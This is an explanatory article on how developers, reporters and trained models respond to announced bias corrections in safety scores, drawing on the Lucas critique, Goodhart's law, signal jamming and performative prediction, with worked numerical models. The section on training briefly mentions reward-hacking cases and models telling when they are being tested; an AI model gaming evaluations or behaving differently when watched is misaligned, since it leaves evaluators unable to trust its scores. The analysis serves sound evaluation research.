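# How people, AI developers and trained models respond to bias corrections they know about

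## What it means for a correction to be anticipated

A bias correction is a fixed adjustment that removes a known error from reports, scores or test results. Suppose an evaluator asks AI developers to rate the safety of their own systems from 0 to 100. Independent audits scored earlier systems 6 points lower on average than their developers did, so the evaluator announces that it will subtract 6 points from every future self-rating. The next ratings are 5 points higher than the last ones. The systems may have become safer, or the developers may have raised their ratings to offset the announced correction, in which case the corrected scores are still 5 points too high on average.

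Bias here is the average gap between the reported value and the true one. The correction is the adjustment, 6 points in this case. The corrector is whoever applies it, such as a regulator, an evaluator or a team training a model. The reporter is the person, organisation or model whose reports, scores or behaviour the corrector adjusts. Anticipation is a change in what the reporter says or does because the correction exists. Nobody has to think ahead or plan to cheat, because a correction can change scores through what a company picks or what a training process rewards.

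### Errors that respond and errors that do not

Staff who sincerely overrate their safeguards have no reason to overrate them further when an evaluator starts discounting their ratings. Their error is much like that of a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy, which stays the same after the owner learns to subtract 20. Staff who inflate ratings deliberately usually have a purpose, such as getting the corrected score over a pass mark. If the evaluator starts subtracting from their ratings, they have to report higher ones to reach that mark.

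Let b(c) be the average bias when the correction is c points. The evaluator's records all come from years without a correction, so they show only that b(0) = 6. Subtracting 6 points works as intended only if b(6) is also 6, as it would be if the bias came from honest optimism. If developers instead inflate their scores until the corrected scores are as high as the raw ones used to be, b(6) is 12. Both accounts fit the records equally well. Even ten times as many audits from those years would only make the estimate of b(0) more precise. They wouldn't help estimate b(6), because no developer in the records was facing a correction. To choose between the accounts, the evaluator needs either scores from a time or place where the correction was a different size, or a good idea of what developers gain from a higher score and what they lose by inflating it.

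### Three routes to anticipation

In the simplest case, a person decides to inflate the score. A safety officer filling in a self-assessment knows that 6 points will come off, wants the system to pass, and settles every doubtful answer in its favour. To do this, the officer must know about the correction, have something to gain and be willing to bend the truth.

A developer can also anticipate a correction by choosing which genuine scores to publish. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally safe, and the safety test has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 6 points above the true level on average, so a developer that publishes only that score introduces a 6-point bias without stating anything false. If the evaluator then subtracts 6 points and the best score no longer passes, the developer may try fifty versions,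 which raises the expected excess to about 9 points. Only the extra 3 points count as anticipation, since the first 6 were there before the correction. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) catalogue the ways a measure fails once people use it to guide decisions, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They call the underlying effect "regressional", because selecting for a high measurement also selects for the error in it, and they regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The safety officer's case is closer to their "adversarial" category, in which someone whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure.

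Training is the route that requires no intention. It strengthens any behaviour that earns a higher score, however it does so. The trade site TDWI (2026) describes two familiar cases. In one, a robot rewarded for speed learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered ground faster than walking. In the other, a simulated racing boat circled repeatedly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Subtracting the same amount from every score would have changed neither outcome, because the ranking of behaviours would have stayed the same. The correction affects training through the pass mark. A team that used to stop training when the score reached 70 now continues until it reaches 76, and the extra training strengthens anything that raises the score, whether that is safer conduct or habits that merely suit the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is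 being tested, makes more such habits possible.

These cases need different remedies. Penalties for lying may restrain the safety officer, but they do nothing about the developer with fifty versions, whose published score would pass any authenticity check. They also don't help when the behavior comes from training, because there is no one to deter.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare untried policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were invalid however well the model had fitted the past. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that the equations in these models summarise decision rules, such as how much households spend out of a given income or how much firms invest at a given tax rate. People choose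 those rules to suit the conditions they expect, including government policy. A change of policy therefore changes the decision rules, and with them the equations that economists estimated under the old policy.

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. The best estimates at the time treated every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit against recessions intends it to be temporary, and firms that expect it to end will hurry to buy equipment before it does. Lucas calculated the effect assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year. A credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as the standard method implied, and one that alternated yearly would stimulate about 7 times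 as much. He offered these figures as orders of magnitude. His model let firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic lag to lower the 4.5 figure somewhat.

The estimates in that example could have been perfectly accurate for the period they came from. Lucas was explicit that his complaint concerned the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it, and better measurement of the earlier period does not remove that difference. A relationship is policy-invariant if it stays the same when the rule built on it changes. The link between the credit and investment is not policy-invariant. Lucas's calculation relies on something he took to be steadier, the firm's comparison of what a machine costs today with what it will earn and sell for next year. More generally, he replaced the fixed behavioural parameters of the standard models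 with parameters that depend on the policy in force, and made that dependence the thing to estimate. The function b(c) is the same idea on a small scale.

Lucas also described an adjustment much like the evaluator's subtraction. Forecasters whose predictions had been running high would lower the constant in the equation by the average of the recent errors. He credited this habit with making the actual forecasts from the Wharton model better than those from its published equations, and he did not object to it for short-term forecasting. But the good record of such adjustments in forecasting is poor evidence that the evaluator's subtraction will keep working, because announcing a subtraction from developers' scores changes the developers' circumstances, while quietly adjusting a forecast's constant doesn't change anyone's.

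Lucas's argument suggests that a corrector can't rely on reporters adapting slowly. He thought adaptation would be slow in most cases, but he called reliance on that slowness "both false and misleading". Some policy changes shift behaviour at once, as an openly temporary tax surcharge would, and the damage from slower shifts still counts. He also thought that responses become predictable only when the people affected and the people forecasting their responses share a view of the policy, which favours rules that everyone understands over a series of unexplained decisions.

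Goodhart's law is a year older and much looser. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His original version was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's origin, describes how central banks wanted to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart meant his 1975 remark as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation.

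*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports later evidence that pointed the same way. In a 1985 study of several developed economies by Andersen, the targeted measure in each country related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. This is suggestive, but it does not separate people's reactions from other causes. The central banks had chosen the steadiest-looking relationship out of several, and some of that steadiness was presumably luck. The relationship would therefore have deteriorated even if no bank or household had responded to the target, just as the best of ten test scores overstates a model's ability.

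Goodhart's law is a reason for a corrector to worry, but it covers "any" regularity, so it can't be used to tell which subtractions will last. The Lucas critique is more specific. Under it, the relationships that should break are those that summarise choices people make with the rule in view. It also includes an explanation of why they break, which allowed Lucas to put numbers on the tax credit. For the evaluator, the critique implies that the part of the 6 points due to honest optimism should survive the correction, while the part that developers add in order to pass should grow. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, similarly treats the law as more pessimistic than the critique, under which forecasters can avoid the problem if they build people's likely reactions into the analysis. The law goes further than the critique in one respect. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set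 a target like to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to do so. An evaluator whose reputation depends on a correction may be tempted to do the same.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a case where a statistician can fully correct for people's responses to a prediction rule. The statistician estimates the rule from clean data and publishes it, and people then alter their own inputs, at a cost, to raise their predicted outcomes. In the simplest version, there is one input, and the cost rises with the square of the alteration. Each person changes the input by w/k, where w is the input's weight in the rule and k measures how costly alteration is. This makes the predictions too high by w²/k, and the statistician can remove all of this excess by lowering the rule's constant term by the same amount.

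A flat subtraction works in this model even though everyone is gaming the rule. The constant term does not appear in w/k, so lowering it takes the same number of points from each person whatever they do, and nobody gains by manipulating more. Intent is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a correction will hold, and the shape of the reward is a better one. With a fixed pass mark, for example, a reporter has to make up every point subtracted in order to pass. The right subtraction in Hennessy and Goodhart's model depends on the costs of manipulation, which the statistician has to know, rather than on past bias, which was zero.

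### Whether a public prediction can be right

The older question behind the critique is whether a published prediction can still come true if people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered in a paper on election polls.

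Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 moves half a point of support to the underdog. A forecast of 60 then produces a result of 55, while a forecast of 56.7 produces a result of 56.7 and is correct. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the argument using a reaction function, p = R(P), which gives the outcome p for each public prediction P. A correct public prediction is a fixed point, a value of P for which R(P) = P.

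Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a value exists if the reaction is continuous and the quantities are bounded. For a single quantity, a graph of the result against the forecast, both running from 0 to 100, shows why. Forecast and result agree along the graph's diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because no result is lower than 0, and ends on or below it because no result is higher than 100, so a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere.

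Even when a correct public prediction exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct prediction. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved. Forecasters may also have an incentive to report something other than what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied experts paid according to a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities as long as forecasts don't influence events. When forecasts do influence events, the report with the highest expected score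 generally differs from the expert's belief.

Continuity is the condition most likely to fail in practice, because thresholds are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed line, so a tiny change in the prediction can produce a jump in the outcome. The paper studies performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts, and does not require continuity. For example, an event's probability might always be one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right in this case, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and slightly above 50 percent is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

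Perdomo proves that if outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may randomise, accurate public predictions always exist, and the forecaster can find them efficiently without knowing the reaction function beforehand. The forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds, using an algorithm that keeps the accumulated errors small, and then picks one of the past prediction rules at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that people react in the same way throughout and that predictions affect outcomes but not the forecaster's inputs. A corrector can meet the second assumption by treating the bias as the outcome and the correction as the prediction, unless the correction varies with the reported score. The reported score is then an input, and reporters change it in response to the correction.

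Accuracy of this kind can also be of little use. In the 50 percent example, the randomised forecast has the largest expected squared error that any forecast could have, about 0.25, while a flat forecast of 0 or 1 would make the outcome nearly certain and reduce the error to 0.01. Safety scores can have a similar problem. A correction of c points is right on average when b(c) = c. If developers add a point for every point the evaluator subtracts, that happens only when they all reach the top of the scale and report 100. If the true average is 60, a correction of 40 then makes the corrected scores right on average, but every system, safe or unsafe, gets a 60.

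## Working out how much of a correction will be undone

Most reporters probably cancel part of a correction but not all of it, because inflating a score both helps and harms them. We can calculate how much they cancel using a small mathematical model with one number for the benefit and one for the harm.

### A reporter with a target

Let t be a system's true safety score, r the score its developer reports and c the correction, so that the evaluator ends up using r − c. The developer wants the evaluator to use a score b points above the true one. (Here b is a fixed number, the wished-for exaggeration, and no longer the function b(c).) Misreporting also has a cost. Staff dislike lying, an auditor may find out, and doctoring evidence takes work. The number k measures how heavily this cost weighs. The developer chooses r to make the following sum as small as possible:

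(r − c − t − b)² + k(r − t)²

The first term grows as the score the evaluator uses moves away from the one the developer wants. The second grows as the report moves away from the truth. Write x for the inflation, r − t, and the sum becomes (x − c − b)² + kx². It is smallest where its slope is zero, which means (x − c − b) + kx = 0. Solving for x gives three results:

- Inflation is (b + c)/(1 + k).
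- Each extra point of correction raises inflation by 1/(1 + k) points. This is the offset share, the fraction of an increase in the correction that reporters cancel.
- The error left after the correction is inflation minus c, or (b − kc)/(1 + k).

If b = 9 and k = 0.5, reports are 9/1.5 = 6 points too high without a correction, as in the evaluator's records. When the evaluator subtracts 6, reports are 15/1.5 = 10 points too high before the subtraction, which leaves an error of 4 points after it. The offset share is two-thirds, so the developer has cancelled 4 of the 6 points.

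The error disappears only when c = b/k, which is 18 here, three times the bias the evaluator first saw. The corrected score is then exactly right, but the developer would still like it to be 9 points higher. Only the cost of misreporting stops the developer from inflating the score further, and with k = 0.5 that cost balances the wish for 9 more points once inflation reaches 18. An evaluator who doesn't know b or k can get the same answer by dividing the first-seen bias by the share of the correction that survives (6 ÷ 1/3 = 18), but this requires an estimate of the offset share.

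Very different developers can produce the same 6-point bias. In each row below, b is whatever value makes uncorrected reports run 6 points high.

| Cost of misreporting (k) | Wished-for exaggeration (b) | Offset share | Error left after subtracting 6 | Correction that removes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 6 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 91% | 5.5 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 67% | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 33% | 2 | 9 |
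| 9 | 60 | 10% | 0.6 | 6.7 |

With k = 0, the developer loses nothing by misreporting and adds back every point the correction removes, so no constant correction has any effect. With a large k, the ordinary correction nearly works. Subtraction works best on the developers in the bottom row, even though they want to exaggerate far more than the others. It is therefore more useful for the evaluator to know how much developers lose by misreporting than how much they would like to exaggerate.

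### What the full correction does to honest reporters

Subtracting 18 points gives the true score for a developer who inflates by 18. A developer who never inflates reports the true score, so the correction makes it 18 points too low. If the pass mark is 70, that developer needs a true score of 88 to pass.

Some reporters don't want to exaggerate but do care whether the corrected score is right. For them b = 0 and k is still 0.5. They report truthfully when there is no correction. When the evaluator subtracts 6 they add 4, and when it subtracts 18 they add 12, so the correction causes all of their inflation. Staff who are honestly optimistic will therefore report the same number under a correction only if they don't care what happens to it afterwards. Those who think the subtraction is unfair to their system may well add some of it back in good conscience.

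The full correction also increases the losses of the developers it suits. In the model's units, the developer with b = 9 loses 27 with no correction and 243 with a correction of 18, mostly because larger lies add more to the loss. It would lose 729 if it reported truthfully under the 18-point correction.

### Signal jamming

Economists call this predicament signal jamming. People distort a signal that others use to judge them, even though the others expect the distortion and allow for it. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed that company managers would sacrifice long-term value to inflate current earnings even though a rational stock market would see through it. Many economists at the time held that managers would not do this, because the market would see through it.

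In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Investors cannot tell them apart, so they treat high earnings today as a partial sign of high earnings later. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Each extra dollar they borrow from next year costs more than the last. Investors cannot see the borrowing, but they understand the managers' situation well enough to work out how much to expect, and they deduct that amount from the earnings they see.

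A manager deciding how much to borrow takes this deduction as given. Investors have already settled on it, and they will apply it whether or not this manager borrows. One more dollar of reported earnings then looks exactly like one more dollar of real earnings. It raises the forecast for every future year by some fraction a of a dollar, and so raises the share price by a/i, where i is the discount rate. If the manager is about to sell a fraction p of their shares, they keep borrowing until the last dollar costs the company, a year later,

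(1 + i)/(1 − p) × (1 + pa/i).

A manager who plans to sell no shares (p = 0) gives up at most 1 + i dollars next year for an extra dollar today, which is the efficient limit. With a discount rate of 10 percent, that limit is $1.10. If a tenth of the shares are for sale and a = 0.5, the manager gives up $1.83 next year for the last extra dollar today.

*Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), uses a one-period version that makes it easier to see why managers keep inflating and investors keep deducting. Managers gain a dollar for each dollar on the share price and pay a cost that rises with the square of their inflation. Suppose inflating by x dollars costs x²/20. Managers then inflate by $10, at a cost of $5, and investors deduct $10 and value the company correctly. A manager who reported honestly would save $5 but lose $10, because investors would still make the deduction. All of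 the managers would be $5 better off if none could inflate, but if investors stopped deducting, every manager would have a reason to start again. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

Unlike the developer with a target, these managers inflate by the same amount whatever the size of the deduction, because the deduction doesn't appear in Stein's condition or Jiang's. If investors deducted $15 by mistake, Jiang's managers would still inflate by $10, because an extra dollar on the price is worth the same to them at any price. Their offset share is zero, as it was for the people gaming Hennessy and Goodhart's prediction rule. The developer's offset share is two-thirds because every point subtracted takes it further from the score it wants, which makes the next point of inflation more valuable. Continued inflation therefore doesn't prove that a correction has failed. An evaluator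 has to check whether inflation grows when the correction does.

Stein's evidence for the theory was modest. His best case is Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer that financed small technology firms through a venture subsidiary. Until 1985, the losses of those firms stayed out of its income statement, so cutting their budgets would not have improved its reported earnings. An accounting change then brought the expenses into its results. The subsidiary's new investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while in-house research spending kept growing. This fits the theory, but it covers only one company over a few years, and Stein wanted a broader study to check whether it was typical.

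Stein also pointed out that managers may have reason to skimp on investment even though share prices tend to rise when companies announce new projects. The economist Michael Jensen had taken those rises as evidence that managers have no such reason. But managers who skimp approve only unusually profitable projects, so their announcements should raise share prices even more. In the same way, corrected safety scores that turn out to be accurate would not show that developers report honestly.

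### Costly lying and the ends of the scale

A rational reader can do more than subtract a constant. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) gives an example in which the reporter has the same payoff as the developer above, with the same b and k. The reader knows both numbers, works out how much a reporter would inflate at each true value, and reverses it. The scale starts at 0 and has no top. Inflation is zero at the bottom, because the reader cannot mistake the lowest reporter for anyone lower, and it approaches b/k as the true value rises. With b = 9 and k = 0.5, the limit is 18 points, and inflation reaches 9 points at a true value of about 3.5 and 16 points at about 25. Over most of the scale, subtracting a constant 18 is close to what the rational reader does.

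The same work covers readers who take reports at face value. If the reporter faces no penalty for lying and a reader is credulous with probability q, there is an equilibrium in which the reporter inflates by b/q. With b = 9 and q = 1/2, the inflation is again 18 points. A sophisticated reader subtracts all 18, while a credulous reader believes the inflated report. An evaluator's correction doesn't help members of the public who see only the developer's own number.

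Safety scores usually have a maximum, which changes the result. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008, published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2009), the true value lies between fixed limits and the penalty for a report is lowest when it is true. Reporters inflate for the same reason as Stein's managers, because the reader expects inflation and would take a truthful report as a sign of a lower value. Near the maximum, however, they have too little room to inflate, and Kartik proves that reporters with the highest values must make indistinguishable reports, however large the penalty for lying.

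His worked example assumes that true values are equally common across the scale. On a scale of 0 to 100 with b = 9 and k = 0.5, every system with a true score above about 78 reports 100, so the reader can only give all of them the group's average, about 89. Below 78, the reader can still work out the true score from the report. Subtracting a constant 18 points does worse at the top of the scale. A system with a true score of 95 can report no more than 100, so the correction puts it at 82, which is 13 points too low.

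As the penalty for lying becomes very large, reports in Kartik's model approach the truth and the crowded group at the top shrinks. As the penalty approaches zero, most reporters join groups that make the same inflated claims. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) restates a standard result for lying with no penalty, which economists call cheap talk. If a reporter wants to exaggerate by a fraction m of the whole scale, reports can distinguish at most j groups of true values, where j is the largest number for which m is less than 1/(2j(j − 1)). A reporter who wants to exaggerate by 9 points on a 100-point scale can reveal at most whether the true value is above or below 32. If the reporter wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the reports contain no usable information.

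Subtraction works badly when k = 0, but the scores can sometimes still be informative. A reader who gives up on exact scores can still learn whether a system is above or below 32. A finer scale would add no information, because the developer would have no reason to use the extra numbers truthfully.

### When the motive is unknown

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows what each developer wants. Suppose instead that half of the developers have b = 9 and k = 0.5, the other half never inflate, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Uncorrected reports are 3 points too high on average. A correction of 4.5 brings the average error to zero, but the inflating developers add 9 points and end up 4.5 too high, while the honest ones end up 4.5 too low. A larger correction would reduce the error for the inflating developers but increase it for the honest ones.

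Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) built their model of earnings reports on this kind of uncertainty, and Nguyen (2015) works through the model in *Reporting Bias*. Each manager gains x for every dollar added to the share price. Across managers, x follows a bell curve, and it is negative for those who want a lower price. Investors know the curve, but only the manager knows their own x. Investors price the company at a constant plus a weight times the reported earnings. A manager then does best by inflating earnings by x times that weight, divided by the cost of misreporting.

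Investors subtract the average inflation, as the evaluator would, and also give each report less weight, because part of the difference between two companies' reports now comes from their managers' motives. The weight equals the variance of true values divided by the variance of reports. Since the weight also affects how much managers inflate, the weight and the inflation have to be consistent with each other, and the model has exactly one such solution in which prices and reports are linear.

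Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that, in this solution, inflation averages 6 points with a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting 6 makes the scores right on average but leaves typical individual errors of 5 points. A different constant would only shift all the errors by the same amount. The variance of reports is 100 + 25, so the right weight on a report's deviation from the average is 100/125, or 0.8. A report 10 points above the average should therefore raise the evaluator's estimate by 8 points. This weighting reduces the typical error to about 4.5 points, and no rule based on the report alone can do better while developers behave this way.

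The lower weight also discourages inflation, because each point of exaggeration now gains only 0.8 of a point. At full weight, the same developers would have inflated by 7.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.25. A corrector could deliberately lower the weight further to discourage more inflation. Frankel and Kartik have analysed this possibility.

The harm here comes from uncertainty about motives, and a strong motive is harmless if everyone knows about it. Heinle and Verrecchia (2016), in *Bias and the Commitment to Disclosure*, extend the model to several companies and find that when investors know the managers' motives, they give reports the same weight as honest ones. *Private Languages* (2026) has a similar result for a different reporting model, in which a known bias changes only the constant term and doesn't reduce the information the reader gets.

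An evaluator may therefore benefit more from finding out what each developer stands to gain than from refining the average correction. Jiang cites evidence from rules that made companies disclose more about executive pay from 2006. The rules gave investors a better view of managers' motives, and investors then responded more strongly to earnings reports, as the model predicts. Heinle and Verrecchia find that companies also bias their reports less when investors can learn from related companies' reports, because each report then has less influence on the price. But companies whose fortunes move closely together are also less likely to commit to reporting at all.

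Uncertainty can even make inflation worthwhile for managers. In Jiang's simple model, inflating only leaves them worse off. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, shows that in Fischer and Verrecchia's model, the ability to inflate benefits managers on average if the spread of their motives exceeds the average motive. This is because investors can subtract only the average inflation, while managers exaggerate most when a high price is worth most to them. With the numbers above, the average motive is larger than the spread, so the typical developer would still prefer that nobody could inflate.

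### The assumptions behind the numbers

The b, k, c model is an illustration. Nobody estimated the 9 or the 0.5 from data on real developers, and the correction of 18 depends on several choices that could easily have been different.

The offset share is constant and between zero and one because the developer's payoff depends on the squared distance from a target. A reward that rises evenly with the corrected score would give an offset share of zero, as in Stein's model. With a pass mark, the response depends on the system's true score. Suppose developers care only about reaching a corrected score of 70, and will inflate by up to 10 points to get there. With no correction, developers of systems with true scores from 60 to 70 inflate just enough to pass. When the evaluator subtracts 6, those with systems between 60 and 66 report honestly, while those with systems between 70 and 76 start inflating.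 Subtracting 10 makes every system pass or fail correctly, even though each system from 70 to 80 is now reported as 80 and every system above 80 gets a corrected score that is 10 points too low. An evaluator who needs only a pass or fail decision could accept these errors, but one who wants to compare the best systems could not.

The model also bases the penalty for misreporting on the gap between the report and the truth. Some reporters may care only about the gap between the *corrected* score and the truth, reasoning that if everyone knows 6 points will come off, adding 6 misleads nobody. Replacing k(r − t)² with k(r − c − t)² makes the corrected score t + b/(1 + k), whatever the correction is. With b = 9 and k = 0.5, that is 6 points too high, and the offset share is 100 percent. Kartik also bases the penalty on a statement's literal meaning, and leaves the alternative to future research.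 Penalties therefore need to apply to the raw report, because an auditor who compares only corrected scores with the truth gives developers no reason not to offset the correction.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) extends Fischer and Verrecchia's model to include separate costs of lying and deceiving. In the original model, raising the cost of misreporting always makes reports more informative. In the extension, raising the cost of lying can make them more or less informative, because it reduces the influence of hidden motives but also holds reporters more closely to the literal language of the report, which is itself noisy. If developers interpret the questions on a safety form differently, stricter penalties for departing from the literal answer could make the scores reflect more of those differences.

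Finally, the model applies to developers who know the correction and have had time to adjust to it. If developers had already submitted their first reports when the evaluator announced the 6-point subtraction, the subtraction might work perfectly in that round and fail in later ones.

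## Choosing how large the correction should be

An evaluator could calculate the correction directly if they knew what developers want and what developers lose by inflating their reports. Most evaluators know neither, so each year they measure the bias again from the previous year's reports and audits and change the correction to match. This is called refitting, which means estimating the correction again from data that the previous correction has already influenced.

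### Refitting year by year

Developers with b = 9 and k = 0.5 submit reports that are (9 + c)/1.5 points too high under a correction of c. With no correction, the audits show a bias of 6, so the evaluator subtracts 6. The next audits show a bias of 10, so it subtracts 10. The corrections then rise to 12.7, 14.4 and 15.6, and continue towards 18. The error left in the corrected scores shrinks by a third each round, from 6 points to 4, 2.7 and 1.8, and falls below half a point with the seventh correction.

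The average error is approaching zero, so this is a success by the usual measure. Over the same years, however, inflation has tripled from 6 points to 18. The average error doesn't reflect this increase because it compares only the corrected scores with the truth. The public still sees the raw scores, and a developer that refuses to inflate now loses 18 points.

An evaluator that also wants to limit inflation should choose a smaller correction. If it minimises the squared error plus one-tenth of the squared inflation, the best correction is about 10.3, which results in inflation of 12.9 points and an error of 2.6. If squared inflation counts half as much as squared error, the best correction is zero. So the evaluator has to decide what to minimise before choosing a correction.

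An evaluator aiming for a correction of 18 points doesn't have to wait seven years to reach it. The first two audits show an offset share of two-thirds, and the evaluator can use the division given earlier to calculate 18 from that. This shortcut assumes that each further point of correction has the same effect as the first six, and that developers had finished adjusting by the second audit.

### When refitting settles down

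*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of refitting. It lets the distribution of the data depend on the rule in use, whereas ordinary statistics treats that distribution as fixed. D(θ) is the distribution of the data once rule θ is in force, and the paper calls D the distribution map. For the evaluator, θ is the correction c, and D(c) describes how much developers inflate under it. The earlier function b(c) is the average of D(c).

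A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly rule θ does on a data point z. For the evaluator this is the squared gap between a developer's inflation and the correction. Refitting chooses the rule that would have done best on the most recent data:

θₙ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₙ).

A stable point is a rule that refitting returns unchanged, as it does with the correction of 18.

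Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting reaches such a point if reporters do not respond too strongly. Three numbers decide what "too strongly" means:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance each point would have to travel to turn one set into the other.
- μ is the least curvature of the loss. A strongly curved loss has a sharp minimum, so small changes in the data cannot move the best rule very far.
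- L limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the rule change.

If ε < μ/L, there is exactly one stable point, and refitting approaches it from any starting rule. After n rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εL/μ)ⁿ times the starting distance. (The paper's own symbols for μ and L are γ and β.)

For squared error, μ and L are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the running example, ε is the offset share. When that share is two-thirds, the distance to 18 shrinks from 18 to 12, then 8, then 5.3, which is the rate the theorem guarantees. When it is 100 percent, the condition fails and the evaluator adds another 6 points every year indefinitely.

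Refitting can fail if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the response jumps, which is easy to imagine among developers. Suppose they inflate by 10 points while the correction is below 8, but give up on passing and report honestly once it reaches 8. An evaluator who starts with no correction finds 10 points of inflation and sets the correction to 10, then finds no inflation and drops it back to zero, and the cycle repeats. No correction is stable, although one just under 8 would leave an error of only about 2 points.

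The theorem makes no assumption about why the data change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, identifies this as the main difference from related theories, which derive people's responses from what they want. As a result, the theorem applies equally to a safety officer who lies, a company that picks its best test result and a training process that strengthens whatever scores well. But the evaluator can't use it to work out ε from anyone's motives, and has to observe responses to corrections of different sizes instead.

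That takes time, and an evaluator also has to choose how much data to gather before each change. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, compares updating after every observation with waiting for a batch. Both approaches reach the stable point under the same condition on ε. Frequent updating works well when people respond weakly. When they respond strongly, waiting reaches that point faster because each update comes closer to a full refit. Waiting also requires fewer changes of rule but more data overall.

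### Slow responses

The basic theory assumes that the data have settled before each refit. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation app, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that when people adapt this slowly, a corrector who can learn only from real deployments may take impractically long to find a good rule. They know of no solution, and they consider refitting practical mainly where the responses can be simulated easily.

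Slow adaptation also makes a bad correction look good. Suppose developers close only half the gap each year between their current inflation and the level that would suit them. After the first correction of 6, inflation rises to 8 instead of 10. The evaluator sees an error of 2 points and raises the correction to 8, then to 9.7. The remaining errors are 2, 1.7 and 1.4 points, so the correction looks almost right when it is only about half of the 18 it will eventually reach. The two-round shortcut also fails, because it gives an offset share of one-third and a correction of 9, under which developers would eventually inflate their reports by 12 points.

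This literature contains little evidence on how people really respond. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated lender, combining a real credit dataset with an invented rule for how applicants change their details. Kehrenberg and colleagues find that most later work has done much the same, and they know of no dataset that records real responses across a range of deployed rules. The theorem is mathematically sound, but simulations of this kind cannot establish whether the offset share among real developers is below one.

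### A stable correction that is worse than none

A stable point fits the data it produces, but another rule might do better once people have responded to it. The performative optimum is the rule with the lowest average loss on its own data:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Unlike in refitting, θ now appears in both places, so the comparison accounts for how the data would change. When all developers had b = 9 and k = 0.5, a correction of 18 was both stable and optimal because it left no error, but this no longer holds when developers differ.

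Suppose again that half of the developers have b = 9 and k = 0.5 while the other half never inflate. Refitting gives corrections of 3, 4 and 4.3, and eventually settles at 4.5. Every corrected score is then 4.5 points too high or too low, so the average squared error is 20.25. With no correction it would be 18, because the honest developers' scores would be exactly right. A correction of 1.8 minimizes the average squared error, at 16.2.

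An evaluator at the stable point cannot tell from its records that a smaller correction would do better. Applied to the reports that developers made under the 4.5-point correction, a correction of 1.8 gives an average squared error of 27.5, much worse than the 20.25 from the 4.5-point correction. The smaller correction does better only after the inflating developers respond by inflating less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the rule. They separate two ways to reduce the loss: *learning*, which means fitting the current data better, and *steering*, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Cutting the correction from 4.5 to 1.8 raises the loss by 7.3 through a worse fit to the current data and lowers it by 11.3 through steering.

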